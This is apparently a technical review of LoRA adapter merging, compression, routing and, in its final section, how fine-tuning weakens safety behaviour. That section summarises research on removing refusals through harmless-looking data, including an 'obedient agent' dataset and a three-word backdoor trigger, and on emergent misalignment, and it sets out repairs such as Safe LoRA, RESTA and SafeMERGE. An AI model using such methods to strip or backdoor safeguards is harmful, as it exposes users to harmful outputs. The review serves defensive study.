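Stopping training early largely removes the trade-off between how well specialist models perform on their own tasks and how well they merge. T5 specialists trained with full fine-tuning scored 82.3% when training stopped after an average of 485 steps, about the same as after 2,048 steps (82.0%). Merging the early-stopped specialists with task arithmetic gave a score of 75.0%, compared with 70.1% for those trained for 2,048 steps. The best stopping point varied widely between tasks, so a single training length suits some of them badly.

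Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorisation. They ranked training examples by difficulty, measured by how wrong the model's predictions were early in training. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of image examples accounted for over half of the remaining loss. The team measured memorisation by training models with and without particular examples and comparing the models' confidence in the right answers. Training on the hardest examples raised that confidence by 0.21 at step 256 and 0.45 at step 2,048, while training on easy ones made almost no difference.

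Merging destroyed much of what the models had memorised. More than half of the examples that a specialist classified correctly but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. But removing hard examples from the training data made merges worse, so developers should shorten training instead.

A higher LoRA rank reduces the effect. In tests with ranks from 16 to 256, higher ranks gave better merges at every training length and smaller declines after the peak. The tests covered only image models. If this also holds for language models, an organisation that plans to merge could use a higher rank without enlarging the final model, because the merged result is fused into the base weights.

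This advice usually comes too late for downloaded adapters, because their training has already finished. Horoi and colleagues ask developers to publish both the final checkpoint and an earlier one, saved when validation accuracy starts to level off.

### Training adapters to merge

CoTo, a method from Zhuang and colleagues, changes how an adapter is trained rather than how long. At each step, it randomly switches off the adapter's matrices in some layers. The chance that each layer's matrices are active rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, then stays at 1.

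CoTo is meant to spread an adapter's contribution to performance across its layers. In an ordinary adapter for classifying textures, the top 4 of 12 layers provided 69% of that contribution. With CoTo, the layers contributed much more evenly.

When two ordinary adapters trained for the same tasks from different random starts were averaged, accuracy on commonsense questions fell to 39%, compared with 79% for two adapters trained with CoTo. The results for merging adapters for different tasks are less clear. This table shows average accuracy in percent over nine language tasks, including two that no adapter was trained on.

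| Merging method | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, CoTo | Llama 2 13B, ordinary | Llama 2 13B, CoTo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fusion | 47.17 | 58.53 | 49.86 | 66.84 |
| Averaging the products BA | 56.84 | 56.66 | 69.35 | 67.05 |
| LoRA-LEGO | 62.21 | 67.19 | 70.27 | 71.57 |

CoTo's 11-point gain on the 7B model was measured with linear fusion, which averages the A and B matrices separately and so creates the cross terms described earlier. With averaging of the products BA, which avoids those terms, CoTo did not improve the 7B model and lowered the 13B model's score by 2.3 points. Much of CoTo's apparent benefit may therefore come from protecting adapters against a poor merging method.

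LoRA-LEGO, which groups similar parts of the adapters before combining them, did improve with CoTo, by 5.0 and 1.3 points. But Zhuang and colleagues copied the results for ordinary adapters from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gain. CoTo also raised scores on single tasks in other tests, so better individual adapters may also have contributed. Like early stopping, CoTo can't help an adapter that has already finished training.

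### Margins

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why merging can work. A classifier's margin on an example is the score it gives the right class minus the highest score it gives any wrong class. The larger the margin, the more a merge can disturb the scores before the answer changes.

Their proof covers a classifier with a single weight matrix and assumes that inputs from different tasks are perpendicular. For an input x from task 1, the base weights and the other adapters then contribute nothing:

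Wx = 0 and B₂A₂x = 0

No adapter interferes with another, so the merged model classifies every task's training examples correctly with any positive weights. The remaining problem is balance. The best weight for each adapter is

αᵢ = base model's margin on its own data/adapter i's margin on its task

If the base model's margin is 2 and two adapters have margins of 4 and 1, their weights are 0.5 and 2, which gives both tasks a margin of 2.

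Real tasks rarely fit this idealised case, so the practical method, MaLoRA, uses average margins on validation data, drops any adapter whose average margin is zero or negative, and tunes one overall scale. Across six sets of image and text classification tasks, its average normalised performance was 93.32%, a small gain over the 92.87% to 93.15% of five other methods. MaLoRA also needs validation data for the base model's original task, which has no obvious equivalent for a language model that writes free text.

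The proof assumes that there is no interference, so it can't explain why a particular merge fails. It also assumes that the base model has no knowledge of any new task, which excludes the predictor that Rahamim and colleagues found most important.

The two rules can weight the same adapter in opposite ways. If the base model fails a task but the task's adapter solves it with a large margin, Rahamim and colleagues' rule gives that adapter a high weight, while MaLoRA gives it a low one. The rules agree only when the tasks the base model does poorly on are also the ones with small margins after training.

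The margin account also has trouble explaining overtraining. Between steps 256 and 2,048, Horoi and colleagues' image specialists became much more confident on the hardest examples, so their margins grew, yet most merges got worse. An adapter with a large margin on its own training data can still merge badly when the tasks interfere.

### Predicting a failed merge

The studies agree that merging tends to lose whatever required the most change from the base model, whether a fact it was far from knowing or an unusual training example. They disagree about whether conflicts between individual weights cause the loss. Horoi and colleagues attribute it to such conflicts, but the share of weights with opposing signs rose only from 7.8% to 8.0% between training steps 256 and 2,048. Their measure of variance rose about sixfold, but it averages the squared changes, so it would also grow if every task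 changed the weights in the same way. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* found little correlation between weight conflicts and failed merges.

*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) tested 28 measurements as predictors of merging success and also found limited value in comparing raw weights. A set of 12 kept most of the predictive power, and the most important of these compared the models' gradients, the directions in which further training on given data would push their weights. Distances and angles between task vectors added little once the gradient and subspace measurements were included.

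Tang and colleagues try to predict how well an adapter will survive merging with a system called MergeProbe. After 10% of the adapter's training, MergeProbe examines its weights, gradients and internal activations on 256 examples. It then recommends merging the adapter, changing its weight in the merge, pruning it or keeping it separate. They report average retention of 91.4% over five tasks, compared with 86.7% for the best merging method they tested.

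These numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs, so they are weak evidence about real adapters. The comparison also favours MergeProbe because it is allowed to keep difficult adapters separate. When it was forced to merge everything, its retention fell to 80.3%, below that of three of the other methods. An operator would also need a collection of adapters with known merging results to train the predictor.

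For a small group of adapters, merging them and running each task's tests is simpler than using any of these predictors. Screening becomes useful with a large library, since 50 adapters can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The screen that takes the least compute is to run the base model once on each task's tests, which requires 50 runs and no merging. The operator could set aside the adapters that most outperform the base model, along with any that have unusually large updates, and try merging the rest first. Nobody has measured how many failed merges this would catch or how many good ones it would rule out.

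## What options lie between separate adapters and one merged model?

An organisation can compress its adapters together, let them share some of their matrices, or keep them all and choose or blend a few for each request. Joint compression saves by far the most memory and lowers average quality only slightly. Sharing matrices saves about half the storage and works best within small groups of related adapters. Choosing adapters for each request saves no storage, and its accuracy depends on how often the system picks the right one.

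### Joint compression

Like the Core Space merging method, *Compress then Serve* represents each adapter as a small square matrix in a set of shared directions. Core Space then merges the small matrices, whereas joint compression keeps them separate, so every task still has its own update. For each adapted weight matrix, the approximation of adapter i is

BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

All the adapters share U, which contains r output directions, and V, which contains r input directions. Each adapter i has its own r × r core, Σᵢ. The developer chooses r, which can differ from the adapters' own rank.

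The method looks for the directions and cores that minimise the total squared difference between the original updates and their approximations. It first scales all the adapters to the same size, so that large ones don't dominate. For any given U and V, the best core is Σᵢ = UᵀBᵢAᵢV. The method improves U with V fixed, then V with U fixed, and repeats this ten times. It then restores the adapters' original sizes.

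A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers, while a 16 × 16 core has 256. But 16 directions can't represent many unrelated adapters. Reproducing them exactly would usually take as many directions as the sum of their ranks. For 100 rank-16 adapters, that means 1,600 directions and cores about 20 times larger than the adapters they replace, so useful compression has to discard some information.

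The paper also shows that if n adapters have equal sizes and are perpendicular to one another, the approximations keep at most r²/n of their total squared size. With 1,000 adapters and r = 16, this limit is about 26%.

The method therefore divides a large library into clusters, each with its own U and V. It first groups adapters with similar cores, then alternates between refitting each cluster's directions and moving each adapter to the cluster that reproduces it best. In a cluster of 40 adapters, r²/n is well above 1, so the limit no longer rules out a close copy.

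With 25 clusters at rank 16, the shared directions use as much memory as 25 ordinary adapters, and 1,000 cores use as much as two more, so 1,000 adapters fit in the space of about 27. If each adapter modifies three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, the library shrinks from about 25 GB to 0.7 GB.

#### Quality after compression

The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral 7B Instruct on 1,000 text tasks and tested the compressed versions on ten of those tasks. They measured how much the words in each answer overlapped with a reference answer, then divided the result by the original adapter's score. The table gives the average of this ratio over the ten tasks.

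| Adapters in the library | Merged with TIES | Compressed, one set of directions | Compressed, several clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.01 | none |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.93 | none |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.04 (7 clusters) |
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.03 (25 clusters) |
| 1,000 | none | none | 1.00 (25 clusters) |

The base model scored 0.28 without any adapter, so the TIES merge of 500 adapters lost almost all of the adapters' improvement. The merge of 50 kept a little over a quarter of it. Better-tuned merges might keep more, but the gap between merging and compression is very large.

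With 1,000 adapters, the average score was 1.00, and scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.72 to 1.30. The lowest was for assigning medical subject headings to texts. The same task scored 0.98 in the library of 500, which also had 25 clusters. Doubling the library therefore lowered this task's score by about a quarter, while the average fell only from 1.03 to 1.00.

The scores above 1 are less reliable. In the library of 500, the task of writing titles for Amazon reviews has a relative score of 1.31, but the paper's absolute scores for that task (30.2 compressed and 26.7 original) give a ratio of 1.13. The clustered results seem to use a different baseline.

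Developers can choose the settings without task data. The researchers recommend taking one matrix from the middle of the network and increasing the number of clusters until the reconstruction error falls below 0.6. They found that settings below this threshold reliably kept at least 99% of performance. But a low average error doesn't guarantee good performance on every task, so a developer would still have to test each one.

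#### Throughput with 1,024 adapters

In a test with vLLM and 1,024 adapters, compressing the adapter library raised throughput to 1.6 times its uncompressed level. Throughput with compression was about 80% of that of the base model, either alone or with one fused adapter. Compression helped because the whole library then fit on the GPU, so the server no longer had to load adapters from main memory.

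The test conditions made loading adapters slow the server more than it usually would. The researchers limited the server to 40% of an 80 GB GPU's memory and let the uncompressed version keep only 28 adapters on the GPU, to match the memory use of the compressed library. They assigned requests to adapters at random and generated only ten tokens per answer, so the server often loaded an adapter to do very little work. Longer answers, or demand concentrated on a few adapters, would probably reduce the advantage of compression.

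### Sharing one matrix of each pair

In *HydraOpt*, Ceritli, Bohdal and colleagues (2025) replace the A matrices of several adapters with a single shared one. They found that adapters for different tasks had similar A matrices but different B matrices. Earlier work had found that A matrices remain similar if they all start from the same random values. The method may therefore suit an organisation that trains its own adapters better than one that downloads adapters trained by others.

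HydraOpt fits one shared matrix A′ and M matrices B′ so that the products B′A′ come as close as possible to the original updates. Setting M to 1 gives an ordinary merge, while setting it to the number of tasks gives each task its own B′. For values in between, the method learns which B′ each task should use. The fitting needs no task data, but if M is greater than 1, the system still has to know which task a request belongs to.

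The main test covered five applications in eight languages, for a total of 40 tasks. The applications were grammar correction, short replies, summarising, changing a text's tone and answering questions. The table shows averages for two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Storage is the number of parameters stored as a share of the number needed to keep all 40 adapters. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how much of the adapters' improvement over the base model remains.

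| Arrangement | Storage | Average score | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 0% | 13.7 | 0% |
| 40 separate adapters | 100% | 30.7 | 100% |
| HydraOpt, eight groups of five applications | 52% | 29.6 | 94% |
| HydraOpt, five groups of eight languages | 47.5% | 29.4 | 92% |
| HydraOpt, one group of 40 tasks | 41.5% | 23.5 | 58% |
| Task arithmetic, five groups of eight languages | 12.5% | 26.9 | 78% |
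| Task arithmetic, one group of 40 tasks | 2.5% | 19.9 | 36% |

In the HydraOpt rows, every task has its own B′. Ceritli and colleagues report losses of 1.3% for the groups of eight languages and 7.2% for the single group of 40, but these are differences in points on a 100-point scale. Relative to the separate adapters' score of 30.7, the losses are about 4% and 23%. One point also doesn't correspond to 1% of answers, because the scores average several measures, such as word overlap for summaries and a different measure for grammar.

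Putting all 40 tasks in one group saves only 6 percentage points more storage than using five groups of eight, but loses another 5.9 points of performance. Judging by the storage figures, the A matrices make up 60% of each adapter, so sharing them cannot reduce storage below 40% of the original while each task has its own B′. Once a group has more than a handful of tasks, adding more saves little storage and makes the shared A′ a worse fit for them.

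The language groups may have been unusually easy to combine. For every application except grammar correction, Ceritli and colleagues made the other seven datasets by machine-translating the English one. Adapters trained on separately collected data in each language would probably have less in common.

Reducing the number of B′ matrices can hurt some tasks far more than others. Across five English applications on the 1-billion-parameter model, separate adapters averaged 43.2 and task arithmetic averaged 30.0. HydraOpt averaged 41.8 with five B′ matrices and 31.5 with two. Question answering scored 61.5 with its own adapter, 59.9 with five B′ matrices and 28.2 with two.

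### Choosing or blending adapters for each request

A general assistant often receives requests that don't name a task, so it needs a router, a program that chooses one or more adapters from the library. Two early approaches are LoraHub (Huang and colleagues, 2023), which combines several adapters using optimised weights, and Arrow (Ostapenko and colleagues, 2024), a router that uses the request's tokens to choose among adapters. Back and colleagues point out that optimised weights may not suit a system that must combine adapters differently for each request and can't train before answering.

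A router that picks one adapter may pick the wrong one. Blending several makes it more likely that the right adapter is included, but the others can interfere with it. The expected score is

p × s + (1 − p) × m

where p is the chance that the right adapter is among those chosen, s is the score when it is, and m is the score when it is missing.

Blending the router's top few adapters can compensate for a poor router, but it lowers the average score when the router is good. Suppose the right adapter scores 100 alone and 85 in a blend of three, and any choice without it scores 20. If the router ranks the right adapter first 70% of the time and in its top three 90% of the time, using only the first choice averages 76 and blending the top three averages 78.5. If those chances rise to 90% and 97%, the first choice alone averages 92 and the blend averages 83.

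Back and colleagues trained one rank-32 adapter on a fictional phone book, and eight rank-4 adapters on an eighth of it each, with the same total number of parameters. The single large adapter ran out of capacity, while accuracy stayed high with the small adapters when the system always chose the right one.

The advantage disappeared with a real router. The next test used the 15 adapters that each stored one research paper, and the router chose the adapter whose paper had the text closest to the question. The answers were much worse than with a perfect choice, and worse than those of one adapter trained on all the papers. Merging the top three adapters with TIES raised the results to about the level of that single adapter.

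The researchers then compared four routers on questions about long documents, using a separate adapter for each part of a document. The QuALITY scores show percent accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, and the NarrativeQA scores show word overlap for Qwen3 8B.

| Router | QuALITY, top one | QuALITY, top three merged | NarrativeQA, top one | NarrativeQA, top three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 37.84 | 42.42 | 19.13 | 21.15 |
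| LAG | 36.28 | 41.71 | 18.34 | 21.25 |
| SpectR | 35.59 | 42.13 | 19.42 | 21.33 |
| Arrow | 33.68 | 39.38 | 21.93 | 21.15 |

On QuALITY, merging three adapters raised every router's score by 4.6 to 6.5 points. On NarrativeQA, it helped every router except Arrow, which had picked the best single adapters. No router was best in every case. Using only its first-choice adapter, Arrow scored less than 2 points above the base model on QuALITY (32.01). Merging more adapters is unlikely to solve the problem, because answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five, even when all were relevant.

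These adapters store facts, and the results may not carry over to adapters for skills. A router might distinguish a translation request from an invoice more easily than it can identify which part of a story answers a question. For facts, putting the whole document in the prompt is also a stronger alternative. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70.2% of the QuALITY questions correctly this way, compared with 42.4% for the best adapter arrangement without the document.

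Blending also adds work to each request. A plain average is fairly simple to serve, because the server can run the chosen adapters separately and average their outputs, though three adapters need about three times as much adapter computation as one. TIES has to compare the adapters' entries before merging them, so the server must build a new adapter for each combination. In Back and colleagues' timing test, answering 30 questions about one document still took less total time with merging than with the document in every prompt, but only because they had loaded all the document's adapters onto the GPU beforehand.

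### Adding, removing and auditing a task

The table compares the three arrangements for a library in which each task began with its own adapter.

| | Joint compression | Shared A matrix | Choice or blend for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | about 3% for 1,000 adapters | 40% to 52% with a B′ for each task | 100%, plus the router |
| Speed | 80% of the base model's throughput in one test | like ordinary adapters | extra time for routing and blending |
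| Accuracy | no average loss, but 28% on one of ten tasks | 4% loss in groups of eight, 23% in a group of 40 | depends on the router |
| Adding a task | serve it uncompressed, then refit | refit the group | add the adapter and update the router |
| Removing a task | delete its core, then refit | delete its B′, then refit | delete the adapter and update the router |
| Auditing a task | test the compressed version after each refit | test the new version after each refit | test the adapter, the router and any blends |

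Refitting is the main maintenance burden of joint compression. *Compress then Serve* suggests running it periodically in the background on a CPU, which takes no GPU time. But new shared directions change every approximation that uses them, so adding one task can alter the answers for dozens of others. An operator who tests each task before release would have to repeat those tests.

To avoid this, the operator could freeze U and V and calculate only the new adapter's core from the formula above. The model's behavior on the other tasks would stay exactly the same, but it might do badly on the new task if that task's update lies mostly outside the existing directions. Freezing A′ and fitting one new B′ would involve the same compromise.

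Deleting a customer's core also removes less than deleting a separate adapter, because the shared directions still reflect that customer's adapter until the next refit. In a preliminary check for leaks between tasks, the researchers tested whether adapters became better at the tasks of the adapters they were compressed with, and reported no gain. Four of the five adapters did slightly worse on those tasks than when they were compressed with unrelated adapters, but the fifth, a stereotype classifier, averaged 35.6 instead of 24.8. An operator with confidential adapters could avoid sharing between customers by giving each customer a separate cluster.

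A router that picks one adapter at a time leaves every adapter unchanged, so an auditor can test each one alone and check how often the router chooses correctly. Blending adapters makes a complete audit impractical because even a library of 50 allows thousands of blends, so users could receive answers from combinations that nobody has tested. The operator could allow only a short list of tested blends and use a single adapter or the base model for everything else.

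## Does a task adapter weaken the safety behaviour of its base model?

A task adapter often weakens the safety behaviour of its base model, even when its training data contain nothing harmful. Some adapters leave the refusal rate unchanged or raise it, while others remove nearly all refusals after ten training examples. Several repairs can restore safety to roughly the base model's level, sometimes with little loss of task accuracy, but an operator has to test each adapter to find out whether it needs repair.

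Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary datasets, including a collection of general instructions and answers called Alpaca. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses scored 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may work against refusing.

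Those Llama 2 results come from full fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) found that LoRA weakened safety more than full fine-tuning did, even though LoRA changes far fewer weights and often causes less forgetting. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on five harmless datasets, covering instructions in three languages, programming and mathematics. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of their harmful questions. The average rose to 22.2% after full fine-tuning and 33.6% after LoRA. They used their software's default training settings, so other learning rates might narrow the gap.

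### Measurements on newer models

Later studies of LoRA adapters differ on how much safety a model loses. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained rank-8 adapters on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) and biomedical questions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, science questions and reading comprehension. Both teams used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe.

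*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates before and after training on harmless data. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports how often seven models complied with harmful requests after LoRA training on 5 to 200 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe, compliant or not refusals, depending on the study.

| Study | Base model | Training data | Before | After |
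|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 11.3 | 28.3 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 14.2 | 22.1 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | science questions | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 27.0 | 8.5 |
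| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* | Llama 3B | harmless data | 18 | 5 |
| *Skin-Deep* | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 harmless examples | 30 | 100 |
| *Skin-Deep* | Qwen2.5 7B | 10 harmless examples | 0 | 100 |
| *Skin-Deep* | Gemma 2 9B | 200 harmless examples | 2 | 68 |

Two studies trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and used the same safety classifier, but unsafe responses rose by 17 percentage points in one and 2 in the other. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes its own repair, also reports a substantial loss of safety for this model and dataset.

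The choice of test prompts probably explains part of the difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined four sets of harmful prompts, and this adapter was safer than the base model on one set but less safe on another. They also report the adapter with the best task accuracy among several ranks, target matrices and training lengths, while Djuhera and colleagues used one training recipe for each dataset.

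The *Skin-Deep* figures are the most alarming, but training examples with harmless content can still have harmful effects. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten passes through them, 87% of its responses to harmful requests received the worst score. The starting rates in *Skin-Deep* are also imprecise, because they come from only 50 prompts. A model that complies with none of 50 requests could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 6%, although this uncertainty is far too small to explain a rise to 100%.

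### What the result depends on

Training on general instruction data seems to weaken safety behaviour more than training on a narrow task. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, trained rank-8 adapters for Llama 2 7B Chat and used the same 1-to-5 harmfulness scale as Qi and colleagues. The average score rose from 1.06 to 2.25 with Alpaca, but only to 1.27 with a dataset of dialogue summaries. The Alpaca adapter was trained on about 50 times as many examples, which may explain some of the difference. Explicitly harmful data do much more damage. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ordinary LoRA models complied with 94% to 96% of harmful requests when 5% of their training data was harmful questions with harmful answers.

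The base model and the learning rate also affect how much safety behaviour is lost. Hsu and colleagues found that, at a suitable learning rate, an Alpaca adapter raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B failed to refuse by only about 3%. A higher rate removed more of the safety behaviour but also made the model much less useful. With full fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. The effect of batch size could be a problem for LoRA, which usually learns a task best with small batches.

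Longer training doesn't always make a model more harmful. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the fifth pass, both 8B models were about as safe as before training. The researchers don't know why safety recovered. If the pattern is common, stopping training early, which helps adapters merge well, could mean stopping when some of them are least safe.

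There is little direct evidence on how an adapter's rank affects safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried ranks 16 and 64, but their plots average over the two. The rank-8 adapters in *SafeMERGE* changed only the query and value matrices and still lost a lot of safety, so a small adapter isn't necessarily safe.

The prompt template can change safety results even before any training. On the same 330 requests, the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave responses with the worst score between 0% and 5.5% of the time, depending on the instructions placed before the request. Operators should therefore test an adapter with the exact template they will deploy. Djuhera and colleagues also list defences that add safety instructions to the prompt without changing any weights.

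#### When the safety test itself fails

An adapter trained to give one-letter answers may give them to safety questions too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this after training Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions. Llama Guard flagged 49% of the responses to harmful prompts as unsafe, although many were only a letter or a fragment. The adapted model could no longer write a coherent answer, and Llama Guard misclassified the incoherent output as harmful. The researchers recommend also measuring the responses' perplexity, and suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format the adapter was trained on.

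Counting refusals can also mislead because a response can avoid the usual words of refusal and still be harmless, for example by explaining the dangers of what the user asked for. In the Alpaca experiment by Hsu and colleagues, 87% of Llama 2's responses contained none of those words, yet the average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5.

### Damage outside the task

A refusal test shows only how a model responds to harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also make it give harmful answers to innocent ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others.

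A very small adapter can cause emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a 2025 experimental setup that produced it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and five datasets that can induce it. A dataset of risky financial advice had the strongest effects. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 pair contains just 8,192 numbers. But the adapter used a scaling constant, α, of 256, so the product BA was multiplied by 256 under the usual α/r rule. The rank-32 adapters in the same paper used an α of 64, which gives a factor of 2. The rank-1 adapter was therefore a tiny file, but it did not necessarily make a small change to the model. The robustness of the effect is still an open question, which *An Emergent Mirage* was designed to test.

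Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activations in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts, which may explain why the damage spreads. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Changing the schedule therefore looks like an unreliable fix for bad training examples.

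Emergent misalignment varies between questions and between answers to the same question, so a test for it needs a wide range of ordinary questions and more than one answer to each. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) samples four answers to each of 240 broad prompts, or 960 answers per model.

### Faulty adapters in a library

A safety fault in a separate adapter, like forgetting, affects only the requests sent to that adapter, and the operator can withdraw the adapter. Merging removes this separation, so a fault from one adapter can affect requests for any task.

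Emergent misalignment makes it important to control which requests reach an adapter. Users have few chances to see how a financial adapter behaves on other subjects if it answers only questions from a financial form. They have many more if a router can send it any request or if they can chat with it freely.

Every adapter also needs its own safety test, because test results for the base model or for another adapter on the same base are not a reliable guide. In *Skin-Deep*, Qwen2.5 7B complied with none of the harmful requests before training and with all of them after training on ten examples. In *SafeMERGE*, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe responses to 27.8% of one set of harmful prompts after training on mathematics, but to 12.5% after training on biomedical questions.

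The test should cover several kinds of harm, including malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues found that harmless training weakened safety most consistently in these four categories, so an adapter with weakened safety could still do well on a short test that left them out.

Adapters from outsiders carry a risk that ordinary testing may not reveal. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three nonsense words followed them. The worst score went to 4.2% of responses on the standard test and 63.3% with the words added. An operator who doesn't know the words is unlikely to find them by testing. Screening the training data also has limits, since none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the "obedient agent" examples.

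### Mixing safety data into training

The simplest fix is to add harmful requests paired with safe responses to the task data before training. The adapter then trains on refusals alongside the task.

The number of safety examples in the training data affects how safe the fine-tuned model is. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Without safety examples, 28.3% of the model's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe. This fell to 17.8% with 100 safety examples and 12.5% with 2,500, close to the original model's 11.3%. Adding 2,500 examples reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems from 78.2% to 77.4%.

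Qi and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate of worst-scored responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Hsu and colleagues found almost no benefit with Alpaca, but they added only about ten safety examples to a dataset of 50,000.

One result suggests that these measurements are noisy. In *SafeMERGE*, adding 100 safety examples to the biomedical data raised Llama 2's rate of unsafe responses from 12.5% to 26.0%, and it took 2,500 examples to bring the rate back down to 12.2%. Adding 100 safety examples is unlikely to have made the model twice as harmful, so small differences between repairs deserve little weight.

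This repair requires the original training data and a new training run, so it can't help with a finished adapter from someone else.

### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA changes a finished adapter and needs no data. It assumes that the difference between a model's safety-trained version and its untrained one contains the directions that matter for safety. For each adapted matrix, it works as follows:

1. It subtracts the unaligned weights from the aligned ones, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The developer can usually use the published chat and base versions of the same model.
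2. It computes C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, and multiplies the adapter's update by it. The result, CBA, keeps mainly the parts of the update that lie in V's directions.
3. It compares the directions of BA and CBA. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold, τ, it replaces BA with CBA. Otherwise it leaves the update alone.

Because C multiplies B, the repaired adapter can keep the same rank and file size. The formula also rescales the update, so some of the benefit may come from weakening the adapter. Shrinking the same updates without changing their direction would help test this.

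Hsu and colleagues report that the share of harmful requests the Alpaca adapter on Llama 2 failed to refuse fell from 87% to 7%, while its score for general conversation rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. There was less room for improvement with Llama 3 8B and harmless dialogue summaries, where the share of harmful requests not refused fell only from 7.3% to 7.0% and the summary score dropped from 49.0 to 47.6.

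The independent test by Vishnubhotla and colleagues shows that the threshold and training settings can greatly affect Safe LoRA's results. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the most accurate Safe LoRA version cut unsafe responses from 6.9% to 3.2% while lowering accuracy only from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest version cut unsafe responses to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%, close to the untuned model's 45.9%. For Qwen3 8B on science questions, even the safest version was slightly more harmful than the ordinary adapter (6.6% against 5.7%) and 10 points less accurate.

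### RESTA

RESTA (Bhardwaj et al.) adds a task vector for safety to the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the unaligned base model from the chat model wouldn't isolate safety, because the same training also made the chat model more helpful. The method therefore makes an unsafe copy of the chat model:

1. It fine-tunes the chat model on a small set of harmful questions with helpful answers.
2. It subtracts the unsafe copy's weights from the chat model's to get the safety vector, δ = θ_chat − θ_unsafe.
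3. It adds a multiple of that vector to the task model, θ = θ_task + γδ. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5.

The same operation made GPT-2 less toxic in the original work on task arithmetic. The developer can reuse the vector for every adapter on the same base model, but has to build a harmful model to obtain it.

Across the five LoRA adapters for Llama 2, RESTA reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2%. Using DARE to drop 30% of the adapter's changes before applying RESTA reduced it to 12.2%. These test questions came from the same set as the questions used to train the unsafe copy, so a separate benchmark gives a fairer test. On that benchmark, RESTA without DARE reduced the rate from 18.2% to 5.9%, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

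Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA lowered task performance by 2.41% for LoRA. Like normalised performance, that percentage is relative to the full score, not to the gain from training. The adapters had raised the five task scores by an average of 4.1 points, and RESTA without DARE removed 0.8 points, about a fifth of that gain.

### SafeMERGE

SafeMERGE changes only the parts of an adapter that have drifted away from the safety directions. It first needs a safety adapter, which the developer trains on pairs of harmful prompts and safe responses. For each matrix in the task adapter, it then runs the same similarity check as Safe LoRA. If the similarity is below τ, it blends the two updates:

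new update = α × task update + (1 − α) × safety update

Here α sets the task adapter's share and is separate from LoRA's scaling constant. Djuhera and colleagues got their best results with α of about 0.7 to 0.8 and τ of about 0.65 to 0.75. At these settings, the method blended 28 to 34 of the 56 or 64 adapted matrices.

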